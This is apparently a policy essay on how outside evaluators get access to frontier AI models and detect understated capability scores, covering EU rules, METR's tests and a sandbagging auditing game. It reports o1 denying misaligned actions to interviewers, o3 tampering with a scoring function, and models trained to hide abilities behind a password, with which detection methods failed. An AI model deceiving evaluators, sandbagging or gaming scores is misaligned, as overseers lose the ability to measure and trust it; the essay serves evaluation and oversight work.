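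Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who sees only the final answer "no vulnerability found" cannot tell whether the model searched in the wrong place, struggled with a broken tool or decided not to look. Without the reasoning, testers who follow METR's procedure may mistake spurious failures for real ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not see o1's chain of thought when it evaluated the model for OpenAI in 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), Apollo instead prompted o1 for brief summaries of its reasoning. These were a poor substitute, because Apollo found that o1 denied its misaligned actions or made up false explanations in 99% of follow-up interviews.

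Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, they can examine and change the model's internal activations and choose what further training rewards. A developer can provide much of this through an interface without handing over the weights.

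Grey-box access lets evaluators see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who collects 100 independent answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities can show that the answer is possible without repeated sampling. They help less in long agent tests, where success depends on thousands of choices.

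Rate limits matter most in those long tests. An evaluator who gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 cyber tasks, with AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, needs 50 billion tokens. To finish in a week, the evaluator must process about 83,000 tokens per second. If the developer allows only 10,000 per second, each attempt gets about 6 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If that also holds for smaller budgets, the rate limit would lower the score by about 10 percentage points. Extending the test to four weeks at the same speed would allow about 24 million tokens per attempt.

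Background information about a model can raise its score, as extra computation can. Developers train models to call tools in a particular format, and a model may make mistakes when an evaluator's scaffold uses a different one. The evaluator can find the right format by trial and error but may not have the days this takes. Details of the training data help evaluators choose which dangerous skills to test, and the developer's own results can reveal an ability the evaluators failed to elicit.

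Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators can use existing prompts and public benchmarks but usually lack the time to build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of samples needed, and good background information reduces trial and error. But a team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can entirely replace another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator with the full training dataset.

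### METR's tests of o1 and o3

METR ran into several of these limits when it tested o1. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's findings, METR had an earlier checkpoint and no information about the tool-use formats in o1's training. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than an existing public model. METR then made small changes to the scaffold, including having o1 choose among six options at each step. This raised o1's performance above that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison, and to about the level of humans with two hours per attempt. The first result had therefore badly understated o1's ability, though the comparison does not establish which model was better, because Claude had only the simple scaffold.

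METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures were still likely spurious after these changes, including failures to use the tools correctly. Suppose a model passes 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. Its score would be 82% if it succeeded at every task it had spuriously failed. The true figure would probably be lower, because an agent that gets past a tool error may still fail for a real reason. METR did not consider its result a good upper bound on what better scaffolds or fine-tuning could achieve. A few months earlier, it had found that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

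OpenAI may have kept the tool formats private to protect trade secrets, and METR's findings do not suggest that OpenAI wanted a low score. But a developer that wanted one could have withheld the same information. METR's effort would have satisfied most rules about prompts and scaffolds, and the missing information would still have reduced the number of successes it recorded.

In April 2025, METR published its evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The work took 15 days and used earlier checkpoints of the models. OpenAI says in its report on the models that it shared some of its internal results and provided context to help METR interpret its findings. METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than it had projected from earlier trends.

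METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites both warnings to argue for deeper access. He concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's summary more cautiously says that METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but that sandbagging would not necessarily have been detectable there.

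o3 did cheat in ways that METR could see. In one task, which asked the model to make a piece of software run faster, METR found successful tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. Tampering of this kind leaves evidence in the code that a model writes. A model that deliberately holds back may leave only an ordinary-looking failure, so catching o3's cheating is weak evidence that METR would have caught sandbagging too.

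### GPT-5.6 Sol and other tests in 2026

By June 2026, METR had better access in several respects. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. With the guide, evaluators no longer had to work out by trial and error which software suited the model, the kind of problem METR had with o1.

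The contract still gave OpenAI considerable control over publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. They had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and not determine METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

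With deeper access, an evaluator's conclusion may depend more on private information, which gives the developer more power to suppress it under such a contract. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but an outsider could have found much of that without special access. A better contract would let the developer remove trade secrets but guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its overall conclusion and describe the test conditions.

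METR argues that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks developers to share evidence about incidents during internal use, the chance that an agent could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR ran one risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026 and began another in August. It also continues to evaluate individual models, and in September it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic.

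### Levels of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that developers, evaluators and regulators can describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Requests before release; checkpoints; a helpful-only version; the chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model chooses words; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Activations and gradients; custom training objectives; full access to the classifiers |
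| Information | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; details of safeguards; statements about internal tests | Tool configurations and settings at inference; detailed methods of internal tests | Scaffold design; full internal reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
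| Suggested use | Minor updates and models that pose little risk | Models with significant jumps in capability | Models with step-changes in capability, or whose release depends on the test |

They match the three levels to standards in the EU Code, with AL1 corresponding to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. They believe developers could already provide AL2, and note that no outside evaluator appears to have tried white-box access on a closed model. The matches are their own interpretation of the Code, which leaves room for disagreement, and they had to rely on public information about current practice.

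The one-week evaluations of the Claude models were too short to meet even AL1. METR's access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself looks close to AL1, since METR does not list fine-tuning or log-probabilities in what it received, but the harness guide went beyond what AL1 requires.

The order of the levels suits security better than elicitation. Charnock and colleagues leave detailed scaffold design until AL3, alongside some of the most sensitive access, but the experiments with GPT-6 Astra and other models suggest that a good scaffold can make a very large difference. A developer could share a working scaffold, or a guide like the one for Codex, long before it gives access to a model's activations. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a helpful-only version with a browser at AL1 might have achieved much of it without fine-tuning.

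*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Good access is necessary for high assurance but does not guarantee it. An evaluator could have full access to a set of weights and still rely on the developer's word that these are the weights it plans to release.

AAL-1 matches current best practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at this level see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so companies could not comply with a law that required them today.

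The auditors' access could include staff interviews, governance records and information about how the company uses its computing power. These could reveal problems that tests of the model alone would miss. For example, an engineer might explain that the company's internal scaffold performs much better than the one it gave the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and criteria, rather than only check the tests a company has selected.

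Access levels and assurance levels would both help readers compare evaluations, but neither includes a minimum inference budget or a required number of attempts. A test with AL3 access could still use a poor scaffold. A regulator would need to combine these levels with one of the elicitation standards described earlier.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code's standards for elicitation and resources apply to both the developer's own tests and independent external evaluations. According to the European Commission, the chapter containing these standards concerns only the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the voluntary Code may influence what governments elsewhere expect of developers.

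Appendix 3.4 covers most of the resources an evaluator needs. Developers who sign commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams should also receive relevant information such as the system prompt, training data and past test results. Their computing budget must allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower the score.

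Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. The Code gives a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. Elicitation needs both kinds of expertise because it may take a biologist to notice that a model's laboratory protocol is nearly right and a skilled programmer to notice that the software cut the protocol off.

Appendix 3.5 extends these commitments to independent external evaluators. It also bars developers from undermining an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that did so could learn the tasks and train the model to fail them, or prepare a response to an unwelcome result before the evaluators finish.

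The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave room for interpretation, since the Code does not specify how many tokens per second are adequate or when a test requires access to activations. It gives 20 business days only as an example, so a developer could argue that an evaluator needs only ten because the method is familiar. Ten days might be enough for a standard set of questions, but METR's experience with o1 suggests that even a familiar suite of agent tasks may need a lot of adaptation for a new model.

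The definition of an independent evaluator is also uncertain. The Code requires that evaluators be free from the developer's control when they reach conclusions and make recommendations, with contractual safeguards. Under a contract like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator can reach any conclusion, but the developer can block publication of some. Officials could accept this if the evaluator may send its full findings to the AI Office. The evaluator's independence is much less useful if the developer can keep the findings from everyone else outside the company.

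Developers can avoid external evaluation altogether in two cases, one of which is when a new model is similar to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause systemic harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or a small increase that does not materially affect risk.

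Under-elicitation in those quick benchmarks could exempt a model from the outside tests that would have shown what it can do. Testing both models under the same conditions does not solve this. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a small budget makes successive generations look more alike than they are. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. A regulator could also ask for a few long agent runs before accepting that two models are similar.

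The second exemption applies if the developer fails to find qualified evaluators. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators. But a developer could make its own search fail by offering unattractive terms or an impossible schedule, so the AI Office would need to see what the developer offered and why candidates declined.

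### The Commission's own evaluations

The AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission can obtain access for these evaluations. Unlike the Code, the regulation is binding, but it applies only when the Commission decides to request access. It does not require every new model to undergo an outside evaluation before release.

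Under Article 2, the Commission must specify the access it wants and the conditions for providing it. It may set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (how much the system can process in a given time). In the cyber example above, the Commission could demand the 83,000 tokens per second that the evaluation needed. An interface that worked correctly but too slowly would then not meet the developer's obligation.

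The Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. This access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This general ban is valuable because nobody can list every possible constraint in advance. For example, a developer that met the required speed but left on a classifier that blocked half of the answers would probably still break it.

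Developers and regulators may disagree about what materially impedes an evaluation. A rate limit that lowers a score from 60% to 59% probably makes no difference, unless the capability threshold lies between those scores. The Commission could settle many such disputes by asking for a short comparison of scores with and without the limit, and treating the limit as material if it could change the decision about safeguards.

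| Part of access | EU Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Version with the fewest safeguards, if it exists and where appropriate | No version named, but no constraint may materially impede an appropriate evaluation |
| Reasoning and internals | Chain of thought, activations and gradients, as appropriate | May include weights and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state |
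| Speed and computation | Enough for long, parallel and repeated runs | Commission may set minimum speed and performance |
| Information | System prompt, training data and past results, as appropriate | May include source code and whatever employees can access |
| Length of the evaluation | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example | No minimum |
| Recording the tests | Not without the evaluators' express permission | Commission may have logging disabled where necessary |

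The time limit mentioned in Article 2 is the deadline for the developer to provide access. The article doesn't specify how long the evaluation will last. Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, had criticised the draft for leaving duration to the Commission's discretion. He recommended a period that matches the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend it. The Commission can still set a generous period in an individual decision, but evaluators cannot count on one.

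Uuk also recommended that the regulation explicitly cover versions of the model from before the developer adds safeguards, as well as the protected product. The final Article 2 does not name such versions, but developers must provide every element of the model that the evaluation needs, so the Commission could ask for a helpful-only version if one exists. If none exists, the Commission might have to use its access to the weights to remove the refusals itself.

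The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk supports this power because a developer that can watch the tests could change the model's behaviour in response. But logs help evaluators tell whether a run failed because of the model or a fault in the developer's system, so the Commission will need to keep good records of its own.

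Finding independent experts may be difficult, because a strict reading of independence might exclude some of the people who best know how to elicit a model's abilities. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access and tokens, and it has worked under agreements with several of them. Uuk proposed letting people with recent but not current industry ties serve until August 2028, and applying tougher rules after that.

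### Security, cost and unsettled norms

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders deeper access. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its classifiers may learn how to get around the safeguards, and a leak could help criminals do the same. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also discuss the risk to trade secrets. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to infer aspects of a model's size and design, white-box access might help someone reconstruct some of its weights, and evaluators who work for several companies may pass one company's knowledge to another.

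Evaluators can run most tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers, using a controlled interface to fine-tune the model or read its activations. The developer can also issue temporary accounts, limit each person to the information they need, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its premises. Financial auditors and other inspectors already work under similar restrictions. Newer tools could allow computations on private data without revealing it, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

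These replies are convincing for AL1 and most of AL2, because developers have already provided much of that access in some form. They are less convincing for AL3, where Charnock and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons with other industries. A company's financial records are less directly useful to an attacker than a model's weights. A sensible next step would be a trial on the developer's premises, limited to the methods that seem most likely to change the result.

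Some security measures also restrict the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that record what evaluators do on the developer's servers, while the EU rules are meant to stop developers from recording and studying the tests. A developer can meet both aims by recording who connected and whether they copied any files, but not the prompts or the answers. An independent party could hold more detailed logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

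Computation may be a fairly small part of the cost of an outside evaluation. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so the thousand runs in the cyber example would cost around $10,000, although a more expensive model could raise this considerably. Staff time is the larger concern, since engineers must set up access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. A longer test may also delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues propose a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each evaluation does not begin with new negotiations. This would save work but would not prevent launch delays, which developers could reduce by letting evaluators prepare with early checkpoints.

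Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits might outweigh these costs, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. This is good evidence that companies see a benefit in the access they currently give, but weak evidence for deeper access, since they also chose the limits. A better argument for deeper access is that it can also correct false alarms. Evaluators with more time and information can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and may find that the model only looked dangerous because an answer had leaked, which would spare the developer unnecessary safeguards.

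Developers can also object that nobody has settled what good access means. The EU Code calls for "adequate" access, and existing standards are new. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, requires sufficient technical access to assess the evaluation's subject, but this doesn't settle what counts as sufficient. A company might spend months preparing white-box access only to find that regulators wanted better documentation. Fixed requirements could go out of date quickly, or become a checklist that companies complete without helping the evaluators succeed.

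Access rules can start with requirements that are useful in almost any test. Evaluators nearly always need the final version of the model, or one at least as capable, with refusals and classifiers off when they test its underlying ability. They also need its tool formats, its chain of thought if it produces one, and enough speed to use the planned token budget. Regulators can decide later about activations and custom training objectives, once trials have shown how often these change a result. A reasonable starting point for the access period is 20 business days, with an automatic extension if, as with o1, most of the remaining failures still look fixable when the time runs out.

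## Detecting offsetting changes

A low score looks the same whether the model is weak or the developer has weakened the test, so a reviewer needs something to compare it with. Six comparisons are practical today.

| Check | What the reviewer compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of settings | The final configuration with the written plan and the rejected configurations | A better scaffold that the testers tried and dropped | Settings that nobody tried or logged |
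| Earlier test and product | The test's settings with those of the last model's test and of the product on sale | A tool that disappeared between models | A weakness present in every test so far |
| Reference model | A familiar model's score under this procedure with its known score | Broken tools, faulty scoring | Faults that affect only the new model |
| Transcript review | The testers' explanation of each failure with what happened in the run | Refusals, cut-off instructions, runs that ended too early | Failures that look like ordinary mistakes |
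| Second team | Two teams' scores on the same tasks | Standard techniques that the first team left out | Limits that the developer imposes on both teams |
| Re-test after release | The reported score with the released model's score | An old or weakened test version, tools added later | Abilities that the product's safeguards hide |

### Records and plans

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of every run. The logs include what the model received and produced, what happened in the test environment, and the judgements of any AI model that graded the answers. Evaluators also record the model version, the company that served it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. They label each log so readers can tell debugging runs from final ones.

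The most useful logs for catching an offsetting change come from configurations that the testers rejected. Suppose testers try four scaffolds on their tuning tasks and get 31%, 48%, 52% and 44%, then run the final test with the first. A published report that listed only the final settings would not show that the other three scored higher. METR expects testers to use the best version they have or to justify which versions they run, so a reviewer with the logs would ask why they chose a scaffold that scored 21 points below the best one. There could be a good reason, such as the better scaffold having found leaked solutions.

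Testers can also preregister their experiments by writing them down and getting them approved before receiving the model. They must then explain any later change. But a developer that leaves the browser out of the original plan has no later change to explain, and one that keeps its own logs could delete the three better runs. Sending each log to an outside party as soon as the run finishes would make deletion harder.

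Where possible, a reviewer should count events in the logs, such as refusals, instead of relying on labels. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* describes cyber tests in which Meta said it ran models "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests, and Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without making clear how often they refused. In both cases, a refusal rate would have shown how accurate the label was.

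### Earlier tests and the product on sale

A test is easiest to compare with its predecessor when the developer keeps its methods stable. OpenAI reported pass@12 results in capture-the-flag challenges for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so outsiders can see that it did not reduce the number of attempts there. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities with the same suite it had used for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, to keep the results comparable.

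Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a test with an unchanged budget can understate ability more with each generation. A reviewer should therefore also compare the test with the product that customers can buy, including its tools, scaffold and reasoning modes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse in Google DeepMind's cyber tests with Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it. A developer that tested only Deep Think, assuming it was the stronger mode, would have reported the weaker result. Google DeepMind tested both, and the model reached the company's alert threshold, an early warning set below the capability threshold itself. More reasoning usually helps, so a drop like this is a reason to read the transcripts to find out whether the mode works badly with the tools or runs out of time.

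### Reference models and degraded serving

Running a familiar model through the whole procedure tests the evaluators' setup, but the new model may itself be run incorrectly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators may unknowingly test a model in a degraded state. The provider may have stored its weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation), shortened its context window or changed its configuration. The software that runs the model may have a bug, or may format conversations differently from those used in training. The risk is greatest when evaluators host a model themselves, but it also exists with commercial providers. Overall scores rarely reveal such faults.

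The network recommends running the exploratory tasks first, checking whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigating any large discrepancy. An exploratory set of five tasks will detect only severe faults. A model that is working properly and succeeds on 80% of such tasks will still solve three or fewer of the five about a quarter of the time. With 200 tasks, the standard error is under 3 points, so a drop to 60% would be clear.

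This check assumes that the published score is right. If the developer got a low score by weakening its own test, evaluators who get the same low score will conclude that everything is working. They can avoid this by choosing a benchmark that the developer advertises, since it wants a high score there. If the evaluators' copy of the model does much worse than the advertised score under the same settings, something is probably wrong with the copy. This comparison would miss a model that the developer has altered to do worse only on dangerous tasks.

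### Failed runs and red flags

Under METR's guidelines, the testers explain why the model failed in each unsuccessful run, and a third party can check the explanations against the transcripts. The third party also checks that METR's procedure allows each failure left in the final count.

Many of the faults that METR tells reviewers to look for would also work as offsetting changes. Token or time limits may end a run too early. A rate limit may make an agent wait so long that its connection expires. The sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from other computers, may block more than the testers intended. Reviewers can find all of these faults in a transcript without having to determine whether they were deliberate.

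Reading every transcript is often impractical, since 100 tasks with ten attempts each produce a thousand transcripts. Evaluators can search for refusal phrases or have an AI model scan for particular faults, as long as people check a sample of the model's judgements. Random sampling also works well for common faults. If a missing tool caused 5% of the failures, a reviewer who read 60 randomly chosen failed transcripts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

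Some offsetting changes produce failures that look like the model's own mistakes. METR's examples of real failures include a model that struggles to use information from earlier in a task. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness caused much the same difficulty for GPT-5.6 Sol by deleting its private reasoning after every move. A reviewer who read only the transcripts could have accepted those failures as real. Running a few tasks with the suspect feature on and then off would be a better test.

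METR also lists red flags in the overall results. An agent's success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If an agent fails many easy tasks, the elicitation is probably at fault. For example, an agent that fails 40% of ten-minute tasks but solves half of the two-hour tasks may be having trouble with its tools or instructions. This check would not reveal a small token budget, because agents run out of tokens on the hardest tasks first, so the results still follow the expected pattern.

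Very uneven results on one task are another warning sign. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs, the software may be crashing or the instructions may have two reasonable readings.

The warning sign most directly linked to manipulation is a score that falls significantly after testers exclude or repeat runs. METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because testers should not use their discretion to lower the total. Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 40 runs, or 45%. The testers discard eight runs as faulty, including seven successes, and the score falls to 34%. If the faults were unrelated to success, seven or more of the eight discarded runs would be successes only about 1% of the time.

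To limit this kind of manipulation, METR recommends that testers change and rerun a task because of suspicious successes only if the task or agent software has a clear bug, or if new human trials show that the task is much easier than the testers had thought.

An honest evaluator's choices can still trigger this flag. Counting cheating as failure sharply reduced METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR explained the rule and published the alternative results, so readers could judge the choice.

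### Declarations, second teams and re-tests

Testers following METR's guidelines declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They also declare that their safety margin is sufficient, meaning they believe their projection will not significantly underestimate what the model can do with more elicitation, scale or time. An internal message about a much better scaffold could later prove a declaration false.

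An outside evaluator can also ask the developer for assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for METR's GPT-5 evaluation. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An automated review of the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

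The public has to take part of this on trust. In a comment on METR's report, Sato, who helped explain the evaluation to readers, wrote that METR redacted the checklist's specific language and some longer extracts of reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. He also agreed that the report should have specified which version of GPT-5 METR tested, which OpenAI's own report made clearer.

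A second team that tries to beat the first team's score provides stronger evidence, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's word. Both teams should use the same tasks. Suppose the first team's agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and the second team's solves 40. The second agent solves 12 tasks that the first failed, and fails 2 that the first solved. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The second team should also describe what it changed, because a gain from a new technique does not reflect badly on the first team.

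Evaluators can do a version of this check with fewer resources by using public leaderboards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) suggest that evaluators follow benchmarks for AI agents to learn which enhancements other people are using with similar models. They note that some of those people have reasons to keep their improvements private. They also recommend that developers document the elicitation process and submit the transcripts for independent review.

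After release, evaluators can test the version that people use. METR occasionally tests released models without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Evaluators should first repeat the pre-release test with the same settings. If the score rises, the developer probably supplied a weaker version for the first test or served it badly. Evaluators can then switch to newer tools and scaffolds to measure how much elicitation has improved since the first test.

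DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders can remove refusals and retrain the models. With a closed model, outsiders can usually test only the product with its safeguards on, so a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. A re-test by outsiders also comes too late to prevent the release.

### When the developer trains a model to fail

Most offsetting changes don't alter the model itself. A developer could instead train the model to do badly in tests, which is much harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic staged to find out how much harder it is.

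A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to perform like a weaker model on at least one set of tasks unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the hidden ability was still there. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size received all five models without knowing how they had been trained and estimated the probability that each was underperforming. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

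In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
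| Cedar | Hid ability on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability only on capture-the-flag tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the honest comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. It was also highly suspicious of Yew, the comparison model in disguise, because it expected a larger model to do better.

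Reading transcripts revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose mistakes closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. Prompting raised the scores of some benign models more than Cedar's. The deception probes responded strongly to Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* cites evidence that probes work differently across models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

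Fine-tuning was far more effective. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to one task from the evaluation, then measured its score on the other tasks. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time before trying the method on capture-the-flag tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other kinds of task did not help, and neither did training it to stop refusing.

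Benign models sometimes improved after the same treatment too, with one gaining 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Oak also gained much more than the 13 points its password unlocked, so the size of an improvement is a poor measure of how much capability a model was hiding. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune models on the same kind of task the evaluation uses.

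Regulators can act on the higher of two scores before they know whether the developer, the testers or the model caused the lower one.

Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. Their results suggest that outside evaluators cannot rule out such a developer by reading transcripts and trying prompts. Evaluators need permission to fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks themselves, along with good example solutions and enough time. If a developer refused to allow this, even for reasons unrelated to deception, it would leave a large gap in the evidence. Fine-tuning on a few examples would not help if the developer supplied a different, weaker model, because that model would lack the ability in the first place. Comparing the test version with the released product would be more likely to expose the substitution.

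The experiment is too small to give reliable detection rates. The red team built both underperforming models in the main game from the same Llama model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities to pursue its own goals. But the blue team did better in a practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of two underperforming models and accused no benign ones, so a less skilful developer might be easier to catch.

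### What published reports let an outsider check

Outsiders without legal powers to obtain access depend on what developers publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found descriptions of elicitation for three of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its 2026 index covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. For tests of cyber, AI research, misalignment and manipulation, it records details of the test environment and elicitation for the same three developers and Meta.

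| Developer and model | Cyber test conditions recorded by the Future of Life Institute in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Thinking off and default effort, with a tool for reasoning between steps; one attempt on one benchmark and ten on another |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A Linux system with hacking tools installed; a version close to the one at launch and one with fewer refusals; 12 attempts in capture-the-flag tests |
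| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A harness that encourages planning; command line, Python and web search; Deep Think on and off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | An agent with a command line and Python on a system built for security testing, with the option to install more tools |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral | No elicitation details recorded |

Meta's entry is a clear improvement on the 2025 comparison. The five developers in the last row include xAI, which published scores on two cyber benchmarks and compared them with other models' scores. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether xAI's scores came from a serious attempt or a quick one.

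Even the better disclosures let readers make only some of the checks. A reader can compare the number of attempts or the list of tools with those in an earlier report, but nobody outside the company can review failed runs without the transcripts or find a rejected scaffold without the tuning logs. OpenAI's report gains some support from outside evaluations by Irregular, the US government's AI testing centre and UK AISI, which used limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

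Specific disclosures also let readers ask better questions. Anthropic reported that it turned thinking off for Claude Opus 4.7's cyber tests, so readers can ask whether turning it on would have raised the scores. On one benchmark, thinking could have added at most 4 percentage points, because the model already solved 96% of challenges on the first attempt. The question matters more for the harder tests, where the model had more room to improve.

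### Separating an offsetting change from an honest one

In a hypothetical case, a new rule requires at least 20 million tokens per task in cyber tests and treats a score of 50% as dangerous. A developer let its previous model search the web during the test. It gives its new model the required tokens but no web search, and reports a score of 42%. The developer says it removed search to stop the agent from reaching real computers.

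The reviewer should first test whether the change affected the score. She has the model repeat the tasks with a sealed copy of the relevant web pages, and the score rises to 55%. The original result therefore cannot justify weaker safeguards, however good the developer's reason for the change was. If the score had barely changed, she could have accepted the test and worked on other checks.

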